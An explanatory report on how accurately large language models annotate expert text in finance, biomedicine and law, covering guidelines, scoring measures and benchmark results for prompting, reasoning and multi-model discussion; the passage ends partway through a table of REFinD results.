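# How reliably large language models label specialist text in finance, biomedicine and law

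## What is expert annotation, and how is a model's labelling scored?

Annotation, or labelling, means reading a piece of text and assigning it a label from a fixed list. Companies, hospitals, law firms and researchers do it because a computer can search and count labels far more easily than prose, and because developers need labelled examples to train and test software. Much of this work needs no special skill. Almost anyone can tell whether a film review is favourable, for example. Expert annotation is labelling text that takes professional training to read, such as company filings, hospital notes and contracts. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can also do it, for a small fraction of what an expert charges. Their accuracy is harder to judge than it seems, partly because the right label is often not obvious.

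In relation extraction, an annotator picks the relation between two things mentioned in a text from a fixed list. Suppose a company's annual report says, "In March, Halden Industries sold its remaining 40% stake in Corvo Freight to Brightwater Capital," and the list of possible relations between Halden and Corvo includes "shareholder of", "subsidiary of" and "no relation". A hurried reader sees the word "stake" and picks "shareholder of", but Halden has just sold the stake, and whether a past shareholding counts depends on the project's rules. The filings used in *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) cover eight kinds of pair, including a person and a job title, and an organisation and a sum of money. An analyst can use such labels to trace who owns or runs what. A wrong label puts a false link into a database, and a bank may then misjudge how much it has lent to one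 group of companies.

A clinical example is harder to settle. A doctor's daily progress note includes an assessment, which sums up the patient's condition and most active problems, and a plan, which lists each problem with its treatment. Suppose the assessment reads "71-year-old woman with pneumonia, oxygen needs falling" and one entry in the plan reads "Atrial fibrillation: heart rate up with fever, continue metoprolol." An annotator has to decide whether that entry deals with the main problem directly, indirectly or not at all. The heart condition is separate from the pneumonia, but the infection is making it worse, so "indirectly" and "not at all" are both defensible. People reuse these notes for billing, selecting groups of patients to study and building predictive models (*DENSE*, 2025, a paper on generating such notes automatically), so a wrong label can put a patient into the wrong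 study group.

In law, an annotator might be asked whether this sentence from a contract is an anti-assignment clause: "Neither party may assign this Agreement without the other's written consent, except to an affiliate." Somebody buying a company needs to know which of its contracts require a customer's consent before they can be transferred. A buyer who misses such a clause may learn after the sale that the largest customer is free to leave. Lawyers therefore read contracts for these clauses, and *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) puts their rates at large US firms at $500 to $900 an hour.

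### How experts arrive at a reference label

Annotation begins with a guideline, a set of written rules that define each label and settle borderline cases. Political scientists call it a codebook. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, recommend that each entry contain the label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what it includes and excludes, and, where useful, examples of both. These details matter because a codebook's definition can differ from a word's ordinary meaning. In one of their codebooks, from a project on political violence in Pakistan, a riot is a violent clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent, but students fighting the police are labelled "violent political demonstration".

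Annotators usually try the guideline on a small batch, discuss the results and revise it. Two or more of them then label the same items independently, so that their agreement is evidence that the labels are reliable. They discuss any differences, and if they can't agree, a third person decides, which is called adjudication. Researchers score a model against the final label, called the reference label or, in many papers, the "gold label".

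Annotating this way is expensive. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *Who Annotates in NLP?* to record how 41 research papers had reported their own use of human annotators, and estimated that the staff time cost €6,300. For the contracts, Hendrycks and colleagues had law students train for 70 to 100 hours and follow more than a hundred pages of rules, and three more annotators verified every label. Hendrycks and colleagues conservatively estimate that the labels are worth over $2 million.

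Even a hundred pages of instructions may leave things out. Researchers often settle doubtful cases in conversation, and *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (2023) warns that these decisions do not always reach the final codebook. A new colleague can ask about them, but a model gets only the document. So when a model's label differs from the reference label, the model, the instructions or the reference label may be at fault, and a single score cannot show which.

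### Why people expected models to do this work

Language models attracted interest as annotators partly because of their low price and an early success on general text. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared gpt-3.5-turbo, then a current ChatGPT model, with crowdworkers, people without specialist training who are paid per item to label data online. Both labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles using the same instructions, for tasks such as deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, and each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the crowdworkers' price.

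The finding that ChatGPT outperformed crowdworkers is now dated, and it was narrower than its reputation. Political science students supplied the reference labels, and the scoring counted only texts on which two of them had agreed, which removes many of the hard cases. ChatGPT's accuracy on the simplest tasks, labelling texts as relevant or irrelevant, ranged from 59% to 83%. Beating crowdworkers is also weak evidence that a model can label a hospital note well. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) left crowdworkers out of its comparison because they might not label specialist text satisfactorily.

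Comparisons with trained people have since become available, and models have improved a lot. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit of research papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the adjudicated label 79.9% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 79.2% of the time. These figures are not quite comparable, because only the first uses adjudicated labels. The model agreed with the individual annotators' labels from before adjudication 74.8% of the time.

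Models can now outperform professionals on tasks with a checkable answer. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) had 12 licensed accountants work through four simplified month-end closes, which required searching a company's files for the right numbers and delivering a table of results. The accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Barton works for Mercor, which has a commercial stake in the subject because it supplies contractors, including experts, to train AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025.

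Barton acknowledges the limits of the test. The task writers built in traps that compound, so one overlooked number could ruin a score, and they expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. The tasks also favoured what models are good at, such as searching files and following detailed instructions. Mercor (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 scored about 56% on the full, harder benchmark from which the tasks came.

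Annotation seems a lot like following detailed instructions, so the accounting result is some reason for optimism. But accountants who disagree over a month-end total can check the ledger, while annotators who disagree over the atrial fibrillation entry have only the guideline, which may not cover it.

### Exam knowledge and someone else's definitions

Exam results were the other reason for optimism that models could label financial text. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 980 questions from mock papers for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. All six reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering) passed all three levels, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I.

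GPT-4o, an older model without that training, gives a rough check because researchers have tested it on both. It passed the same exams. When it had to answer directly, with no worked reasoning, it scored 80.0% on Level I and 71.6% on Level II, where each question has three options. In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) also prompted GPT-4o for direct answers, asking it to sort sentences about monetary policy into three stances. It matched the experts on 67.6%. That is somewhat lower than its Level II score, but the two tests differ in too many ways for the gap alone to prove anything.

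The better argument concerns what fixes the right answer. An exam question has the answer that the profession as a whole accepts, and a model can absorb that from textbooks. A label has the answer that one project chose. Halterman and Keith give the example of "protest": the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while another widely used scheme for coding events excludes gatherings of that kind. The same news story can therefore be a protest in one dataset and not in the other, with no mistake in either. Knowing more about protests does not help an annotator choose. It can even hurt, if the annotator trusts a general idea of the word over the definition on the page. (Ethics, perhaps the part of the financial exams closest to applying a rulebook to an awkward case, is also where the best reasoning models did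 worst, with errors on roughly 17% to 21% of the Level II questions.)

Current models at least respond to the definition they are given. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three models, including Claude Sonnet 5, label the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts such as terrorism and hate speech. Swapping the definition changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the model and concept, and in every case changed more labels than rewording a definition did. The 61.0% figure is a poor guide because it comes from one-sentence claims that lacked the facts some of the definitions required. The experiment also had no reference labels, so it could not measure whether the models applied the definitions correctly.

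Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a harsher test on small open models. They shuffled the definitions among the labels, so that a name such as "rally" had another category's definition, and checked whether the model followed the name or the definition. On news reports of US protests, Mistral-7B gave the label matching the new definition 10.75% of the time and the label from the original scheme 55.8% of the time. A much larger model might do better. Ordinary tests can miss this weakness because, when a label's name and definition agree, a model can score well without using the definition. Its errors then appear only in the borderline cases that experts wrote the guideline to settle.

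### What the scores measure

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's label matches the reference label. It works well when the labels are about equally common, which is rarely the case in specialist text.

Imagine 1,000 sentences from company filings and a model that must choose among three labels, with these (invented) results:

| Label | Cases in the reference | Times the model used it | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
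|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no relation | 800 | 818 | 780 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| employee of | 180 | 180 | 160 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| acquired by | 20 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Accuracy is high, at 942 out of 1,000, or 94.2%. But the model found only two of the twenty acquisitions, so it is close to useless for somebody who wants a list of them.

Precision and recall show this. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are right. The model used "acquired by" twice and was right both times, so its precision is perfect. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model found, here 2 of 20. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two, so the bottom row has a low F1 despite its perfect precision.

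Macro F1 summarises the whole task in one figure by averaging the labels' F1 scores with equal weight, and here it is 0.68. Micro F1 pools all the individual decisions before calculating, so common labels have more influence. When every item gets exactly one label, micro F1 over all labels equals accuracy, which is 0.94 here. Some scorers leave "no relation" out of the pool because they don't think a model should get credit for finding nothing, and micro F1 then drops to 0.85. The same set of answers can therefore score 0.94, 0.85 or 0.68, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which measure each one reports.

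Contracts are the extreme case, because Hendrycks and colleagues found that for any one of their 41 labels, only about 0.25% of a contract's text is relevant on average. Software that highlighted nothing would be right about 99.75% of the text. They therefore measured the precision a system could reach while still finding 80% of the relevant passages. At a precision of about 30%, a lawyer reads roughly two irrelevant clauses for every relevant one, which is a nuisance but much less work than reading a hundred pages. Someone assembling training data may prefer higher precision, even if the system finds fewer relevant clauses, because a missed clause does little harm while a wrongly highlighted one trains the software on an error.

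Kappa deals with a different problem, which is that two annotators, or an annotator and a model, will agree on some items by luck. The formula is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the agreement observed and Pₑ the agreement that chance alone would produce. The top line is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom line is the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

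Suppose two annotators each sort 200 sentences into "relation" and "no relation". Each uses "no relation" for 80% of them, and they agree on 170 sentences, or 85%. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, we would expect them both to choose "no relation" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the sentences and both to choose "relation" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is thus 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 / 0.32, or about 0.53. Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because the annotators agree mostly on the more common label. They agree on "no relation" 145 times and on "relation" 25 times, and they disagree on the other 30 sentences. Of the 55 sentences that at least one of them labelled "relation", they agree on fewer than half.

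The 80% in this example is realistic. "No relation" makes up 79.5% of the items in one large general collection for relation extraction and 45.5% in a collection from company filings, according to *Enhancing Language Models for Financial Relation Extraction with Named Entities and Part-of-Speech* (2024). If one of two labels had a 45.5% share, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. So kappa depends on how common the labels are as well as on how careful the annotators were. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a more extreme example, in which two examiners judged 60 eyes and agreed on 88% of them. Kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the agreed answers were "yes". Rebalancing the data to make "yes" and "no" about equally common raised kappa to 0.77, with agreement still at 88%.

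## How did leading models score across the three fields, and did extra reasoning help?

The main tests of language models as expert annotators are a study that Tseng and colleagues published in October 2024 and their follow-up in August 2025. Both used datasets that experts had labelled under a written guideline. The team gave a model the guideline and one item at a time, told it that it was an expert in the field, and asked for a label without any explanation. They measured accuracy as the share of answers that matched the reference label. They kept the prompt wording the same for every dataset and made little effort to tune it, because they wanted to know what the models could do with a basic prompt.

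The 2024 study used two datasets from each field. In finance, REFinD is a relation-extraction task on company filings, and in FOMC the models judge whether a sentence from the US Federal Reserve points towards looser monetary policy, tighter policy or neither. In biomedicine, AP-Relation is the task from the atrial fibrillation example, and in CODA-19 the models identify which parts of a coronavirus paper's abstract give the background, purpose, method or findings. In law, the models identify the type of a contract clause in CUAD, and in FoDS they identify what a paragraph of a court decision does, such as recounting the facts or announcing the ruling.

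The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the datasets ordered roughly from highest scores to lowest. The last two rows show reasoning models, and the other models answered directly.

| Year | Model | CUAD | CODA-19 | FOMC | REFinD | AP-Relation | FoDS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.8 | 64.4 | 60.4 | 47.4 | 58.9 | 37.1 | 56.7 |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.6 | 73.2 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 54.8 | 42.8 | 63.9 |
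| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 80.8 | 65.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 71.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 82.2 | 79.3 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 65.8 | 44.4 | 67.8 |
| 2025 | Claude 3 Opus | 83.5 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 64.0 | – | 47.0 | 64.2 |
| 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 63.5 | – | 43.0 | 65.3 |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 84.5 | 74.0 | 68.5 | 67.5 | – | 44.5 | 67.8 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.5 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 59.0 | – | 47.0 | 68.7 |
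| 2025 | o3-mini | 87.0 | 82.0 | 73.0 | 71.5 | – | 46.5 | 72.0 |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.5 | 84.5 | 74.0 | 73.0 | – | 46.5 | 72.9 |

The dataset matters much more than the model. Every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 80% and 87% on contract clauses and below 50% on court decisions. The number of labels doesn't explain this, since the contract task has 32 and the court task has seven. The models also did worse on the Federal Reserve sentences, which have only three labels, than on the contracts. I suspect the cause is something like overlap between labels. A clause that requires insurance looks nothing like one that bans hiring the other side's staff, but a paragraph of a judgment can state a rule and apply it in the next sentence.

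Tseng and colleagues also made the contract task easier than a lawyer's job. They gave the models clauses that had already been extracted, whereas the annotators who built the dataset had to find the relevant passages in whole contracts. The court-paragraph task looks simpler than the contract task, and *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting frontier models, uses the same 367 paragraphs as a basic test of legal comprehension.

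Tseng and colleagues concluded from the 2024 scores that the models were 32.2% to 43.3% behind human experts. No expert took the test, and the figures are 100 minus each model's average accuracy, which was 67.8% for GPT-4o and 56.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This comparison is valid only if a second expert with the same guideline would match every reference label, and trained annotators rarely come close to that. By the same method, each of the two human annotators in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit of research papers would be about 21% behind the other.

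The 2024 paper applies a different standard to exams. Its opening chart divides the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by the 89.8% that human experts achieve. In 2025 Tseng and colleagues explained that they had not recruited people for comparison because the original annotators were highly selected, and newcomers might do worse simply because they were not. This is a fair reason, but it leaves the gap between models and experts unmeasured.

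The clinical-note scores deserve the least weight. AP-Relation, the only clinical-note dataset, contributed just 73 items, against 367 to 508 for each of the others, so its margin of error is about eleven points either way. Yet it counted for a sixth of every model's average, enough to change the order of two models. Claude 3 Opus averages 64.9% across all six datasets and Gemini 1.5 Pro 63.9%, but without the clinical notes Gemini leads by 65.8% to 63.6%. Tseng and colleagues dropped the dataset in 2025, which left research abstracts as the only biomedical text in the follow-up.

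### Chain of thought, self-consistency and self-refine

Direct prompting does not let a model work through a hard case before answering, so Tseng and colleagues also tried three techniques that had raised scores on other kinds of task.

The simplest reasoning method is chain of thought, in which the prompt includes the phrase "Let's think step by step" and asks for the reasoning before the label. Before labeling the atrial fibrillation entry, a model might write that the main problem is pneumonia, that the fever is raising the heart rate, and that under the guideline, complications of the main problem count as indirect.

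Self-consistency runs chain of thought five times on the same item and takes the most common label. The researchers raise the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to 0.7 so that the answers differ.

In self-refine, the model labels the item and gives its reasoning, reviews that answer for problems such as not following the guideline, and then writes a new answer based on the review.

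In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three reasoning methods on GPT-4o. Its average score rose from 67.8% to 68.7% with chain of thought, 69.0% with self-refine, and 69.6% with self-consistency, which cost about three times as much. The paper marks many of the individual gains as statistically significant, but an ordinary comparison of right and wrong answers could not have produced those marks. For example, it marks self-consistency's gain of one contract clause out of 500 (0.2 points) and a gain of two clinical notes out of 73, but not a gain of 19 filings out of 500.

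In the follow-up by Tseng and colleagues, chain of thought lowered the average of all four non-reasoning models by between 0.4 and 1.7 points, and it lowered 15 of the 20 individual scores. They tested the other two techniques only on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Self-refine lowered their scores by 1.4 and 0.3 points respectively, and self-consistency raised them by 0.7 and 0.2.

These results conflict less than the papers' summaries suggest. GPT-4o is the only model with chain-of-thought scores in both years. On the five datasets that the studies share, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score by 0.7 points in 2024 and lowered it by 0.4 points in 2025, a loss of four items out of 1,000. Scores on samples of this size vary by more than that. For example, with direct prompting, GPT-4o scored 79.3% on 508 coronavirus abstracts in 2024 and 74.0% on 200 of them in 2025. The rest of the difference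 comes partly from the clinical notes, which raised the 2024 average, and partly from the three additional models, all of which lost more than GPT-4o did.

Writing out the reasoning made little difference in finance and biomedicine and probably did some harm in law. In 2025, the four models together gave 51 fewer correct answers out of 4,000 with chain of thought than without it. The two legal datasets accounted for 42 of those, and every model scored lower there. GPT-4o had also scored lower on both with chain of thought in 2024. On the Federal Reserve sentences, the four models together gained two correct answers.

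Tseng and colleagues suspect that the models misread the guideline or the text at the outset, in which case further steps only build on the misreading. Self-refine may have a simpler problem with its prompts. The second prompt tells the model to find potential problems in its answer, even when the answer is right, and the third asks for an improvement based on the problems found, whether or not there were any.

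Newer models have shown the same weakness on other material. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Claude Opus 4.6 classified documents from two datasets, and chain of thought typically scored below direct prompting. Some of that loss may come from formatting errors rather than wrong classifications, because the scoring treated any answer in the wrong format as an error.

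### Did reasoning models do better?

Reasoning models work through a problem without being told to in the prompt. In 2025 Tseng and colleagues tested two of them, OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium setting and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on. The two models averaged 72.0% and 72.9%, against 68.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the other four.

For their significance tests, however, Tseng and colleagues used a stricter comparison. On each dataset they compared the reasoning models with the non-reasoning model that scored highest there, which was GPT-4o on the company filings and Gemini 2.0 Flash on most of the rest. Nobody planning an annotation project can choose a model this way, because the scores aren't known until afterwards. Picking the highest of four scores on 200 items also tends to favour a model that got lucky.

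They used McNemar's test, which compares two models using only the items that one got right and the other got wrong. Two equally good models should split those items about evenly. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if the models were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison (p-values) | REFinD | FOMC | CODA-19 | CUAD | FoDS |
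|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini against best direct answer | 0.230 | 0.728 | 0.533 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| o3-mini against best chain of thought | 0.093 | 0.249 | 0.150 | 0.263 | 0.856 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet against best direct answer | 0.135 | 0.500 | 0.110 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet against best chain of thought | 0.043 | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.332 | 0.839 |

Only two of the twenty comparisons pass. Tseng and colleagues concluded that reasoning models did not yet offer a substantial advantage for this work, but 200 items are too few to establish that. The 95% margin of error on an accuracy p, measured on n items, is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 70% accuracy on 200 items, that is 0.064, or about six points either way. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,000 items.

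A paired test such as McNemar's can detect smaller differences than that margin suggests, because both models answer the same items, but it is still weak at this sample size. On the coronavirus abstracts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 79.5%. The p-value of 0.110 corresponds to 21 items that only Claude got right and 11 that only Gemini got right. With 32 such items, the split would have to reach 23 to 9, a gap of seven points, to be significant. The test would detect a true five-point advantage only about one time in three, so finding no significant gain is weak evidence that there was none.

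Outside law, the results lean towards a gain from extra reasoning. Estimating the counts from the p-values in the same way for the filings and the Federal Reserve sentences, and adding the abstracts, gives 69 items that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet got right and 43 that only its rival did (p-value about 0.02). Choosing these three datasets after seeing the results makes the p-value too low, so it is only a hint of a gain. On the contracts and court decisions, neither reasoning model beat the best direct answer by more than half a point.

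Even a solid gain would not show that reasoning caused it, because the reasoning models were also newer and differed in other ways. Switching reasoning on and off in a single model is a cleaner test. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *BizCompass*, a large collection of business tasks. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Federal Reserve sentences, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The model scored 67.1% without reasoning and 67.7% with it. These percentages fit a test set of 496 sentences, which would make the gain three sentences.

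### Voting and discussion

Models, like human annotators, can settle hard cases by voting or discussion. Voting helps when the voters make different mistakes. If three annotators each label 70% of items correctly and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of items and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. If all three fail on the same 30% of items, the majority is right on 70%, the same as a single annotator.

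Self-consistency, which takes five votes from one model, beat a single chain of thought by only about one point for GPT-4o in both years. Five independent annotators who were each 70% accurate would reach 83.7% by majority vote. The model's five answers must share nearly all their errors, as one would expect when the same model reads the same guideline. It gets some items right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, so asking again rarely changes the result.

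Majority voting can also lower accuracy. With two labels to choose from and three independent annotators who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 42.5% of the time. The court decisions have seven possible labels, so the right label can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among the others, but not if the models favour the same wrong label.

Different models should make more varied mistakes than one model asked repeatedly. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues combined GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, first by majority vote and then by discussion. Both methods did slightly better than the average of the three models, but neither beat the best single model, which was usually GPT-4o. Combining models costs more, but it is still useful when you can't tell in advance which model will be best.

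The discussion copies the way human annotators reach agreement:

1. Each of three models labels the item using chain of thought.
2. If all three labels match, that label is final.
3. If not, each model receives all three labels with the reasoning behind them and labels the item again. The prompt allows it to keep its answer if the others' reasons are unconvincing.
4. The models repeat this for at most two rounds, after which the majority label wins.

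In 2025 Tseng and colleagues had three trios of models discuss their labels in rounds. One trio combined two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, with GPT-4o. Another combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the third had no reasoning model. Accuracy rose on all five datasets over successive rounds, and discussion did better than a simple vote on the first labels. The trios with a reasoning model did better than the trio without one. Fewer than ten items remained unsettled after two rounds.

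The gain from discussion may be smaller than it looks, because the models start from chain-of-thought labels, which in the same study were worse on average than direct answers for every non-reasoning model. Discussion may therefore partly recover what chain of thought had lost. Agreement between the models also rose to a near-perfect kappa, but this means little because the models had read one another's answers.

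Tseng and colleagues then estimated how much better discussion could have done. They assumed that no model first proposes the right label partway through a discussion, so an item is recoverable only if at least one of the three first labels was right. The share of recoverable items is the upper bound on accuracy. For three annotators who are each 70% accurate, it would be 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% if their errors were independent and 70% if their errors were identical. The discussions did not always reach the bound. Reaching it is hard, since the group would have to pick the right label whenever any model started with it, even if the other two began with the same wrong label.

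The way the models revised their labels explains part of the shortfall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its first label, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, but often in the wrong direction. The 2024 discussions showed a similar imbalance: GPT-4o tended to keep its correct answers, while Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to abandon its own and follow the others. On the clinical notes, discussion sometimes lowered accuracy.

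Tseng and colleagues suggest that Claude may behave this way because it is overconfident, or because its arguments persuade the other models even when it is wrong. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, but swapping the arguments while keeping the labels fixed would be one way to test them. Either way, a consensus that includes such a model can largely be that model's first answer, adopted by the other two. The initial disagreement may be more useful to keep, since it marks the items an expert should look at.

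### Newer models and a harder task

Later tests have covered only some of the same material, mostly the Federal Reserve sentences, where scores have barely changed. In Hao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 63.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64.1% and Claude 4 Opus 65.7%, while Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, scored 70.0%. Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Decision Models for Financial NLP*, tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each allowed label without writing text. On 1,000 of the sentences, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 66% and a system called Jev scored 73%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 74% the year before.

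These scores aren't strictly comparable because the samples and prompts differ. Liu and colleagues gave each label a one-sentence definition, while Tseng and colleagues supplied a detailed guideline. GPT-6 Luna is also a cheap model, at two to five cents per 1,000 English sentences, so its score doesn't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do with time to reason. Still, it scored 96% on the sentiment of ordinary financial news, so it isn't bad at labelling financial text in general. The models may also have been trained on these public datasets, which would raise their scores. A score that stays near 70% through several generations of models would be expected if the guideline or the reference labels limited it, but these tests alone can't confirm that.

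Results on court decisions look better. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), GPT-5.4 labelled passages by their function, using five defined labels, and reached a macro F1 of 0.79. The dataset is different from FoDS and has fewer labels, so the improvement on the 47% for FoDS could come from the task as much as from the model. GPT-5-mini scored 0.76 with the surrounding text and 0.70 without it. The models in the FoDS test received only one paragraph at a time, which may explain some of their errors.

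In all these tasks, the model is given a passage to label, but annotators often have to find the passage as well. Goyal, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Span Annotation*, tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-Mini, on finding and labelling passages together. The model had to copy out a document word for word and put tags around each relevant stretch of text, or span. An answer counted only if the start, the end and the label all matched the reference. The researchers sampled 100 documents from each of five datasets, two of which need specialist knowledge. FiNER-139 contains sentences from company filings in which certain figures carry one of 139 accounting tags, and EBM-NLP contains clinical trial abstracts with 17 labels for participants, treatments and outcomes.

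Each model was tested with three prompts, which gave the label names alone, the names with definitions, or the definitions with three worked examples. On the company filings, adding definitions raised the F1 score from 8.8% to 57.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 1.2% to 35.7% for GPT-5-Mini. Adding examples did not help most models further, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 53.0%. On the clinical trials the gains were smaller, but examples did help. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 22.4% with names alone to 31.8% with definitions and 36.3% with examples, and the best score by any model was 36.9%.

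Definitions did not help where the labels were already familiar. All eight models did best with the label names alone when marking personal data, such as names and account numbers, in made-up financial documents. Goyal and colleagues write that definitions also lowered scores on a second personal-data dataset, but their results show changes of less than two points, some up and some down. A language model wrote most of the definitions from the label names, and the researchers checked them against the datasets' documentation. None came from the original experts, so a definition that lowered scores may have differed from how the annotators applied the label.

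These F1 scores can't be compared with the accuracies in the table because the task is harder and the scoring stricter. They are also imprecise. The filings dataset averages 0.3 tagged figures per sentence, so 100 random sentences contain only about 30 tagged figures. A rise from 8.8% to 57.5% is too large to be chance, but the differences between models scoring around 30% to 35% mean little.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that models mainly fail by missing spans entirely, and that they place boundaries well on the spans they find. They base this on a lenient score that forgives small boundary errors and was on average less than three points higher than the strict score. But for spans shorter than 100 characters, the lenient score forgives an error of only one character, so a span with a stray "the" is marked wrong under both scores. In their worked example, the open model GPT-OSS-120B missed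 the participants' ages, but it also marked a whole phrase about diagnoses as the sample size when the reference labels covered only the numbers. Which error is more common matters to anyone using the output, because a reviewer can trim a span that is too long but has nothing to alert them to a missing one.

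## Where do models go wrong on financial documents and central-bank statements?

The models that tagged figures in company filings seem to have failed mostly by missing them. Models asked to name the relation between two things in a filing have tended instead to report relations that the text doesn't support. The best evidence comes from REFinD, the relation-extraction dataset on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% in 2025.

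### Relations in company filings

*REFinD* (Kaur, Smiley and colleagues, 2023) contains 28,676 items, each a sentence with two marked phrases, taken from the annual and quarterly reports that US-listed companies filed in 2016 and 2017. The annotator picks the relation between the two phrases. There are eight kinds of pair: a person with a job title, organisation, university or government agency, and an organisation with a place, date, sum of money or another organisation. The dataset has 22 labels, including "no/other relation", but only some apply to each kind of pair. For an organisation and a date, the options are "formed on", "acquired on" and "no/other relation".

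Some of the labeling rules would surprise a newcomer. In trial rounds, annotators were unsure whether a relation that had ended still counted, so the team worded the labels to cover past and present, as in "has/had shares of". Halden Industries, which had just sold its stake in Corvo Freight, therefore still gets the shareholder label. A person who only sits on a company's board is labeled a "member", not an "employee". One company counts as having acquired another if it owns more than half of the shares.

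Crowdworkers mislabeled a sentence about the Mississippi Power Company. The company's predecessor, which had the same name, was founded as a Maine corporation on November 24, 1924. Mississippi gave it permission to operate there on December 23 of that year, and Alabama did the same in 1962. Asked how the company related to the date December 23, 1924, crowdworkers chose "formed on", but the experts chose "no/other relation" because the company had existed for a month by then. Annotators have to match each date to its own event, which is easy to get wrong here because the sentence does contain a formation date and the wrong date appears next to the state in the company's name.

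That example comes from *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators*, which a JPMorgan team published in March 2024. The team tested GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and MPT Instruct, a small open model, on 3,598 REFinD items. The six prompts were a short task description, the full crowdworker instructions, and four prompts with one or five worked examples, with or without reasoning. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. With the full instructions, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 68.5% and an accuracy of 64.6%, compared with 38.6% and 40.7% for the crowdworkers. PaLM 2 reached 62.2% and 53.8%. Labelling the whole set with GPT-4 cost between $24 and $51, depending on the prompt, and the team estimated that a single crowdworker on the US minimum wage would cost $389.

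Accuracy varies widely between kinds of pair, which the averages don't show. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the full instructions, and the last column gives the accuracy of answering "no relation" every time.

| Kind of pair | Items | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | Always "no relation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and job title | 655 | 80 | 89 | 0 or more |
| Organisation and place | 710 | 36 | 76 | 8 or more |
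| Organisation and date | 554 | 45 | 74 | 78 or more |
| Person and organisation | 485 | 32 | 70 | 0 or more |
| Organisation and money | 281 | 29 | 43 | 69 or more |
| Two organisations | 913 | 22 | 37 | 67 or more |

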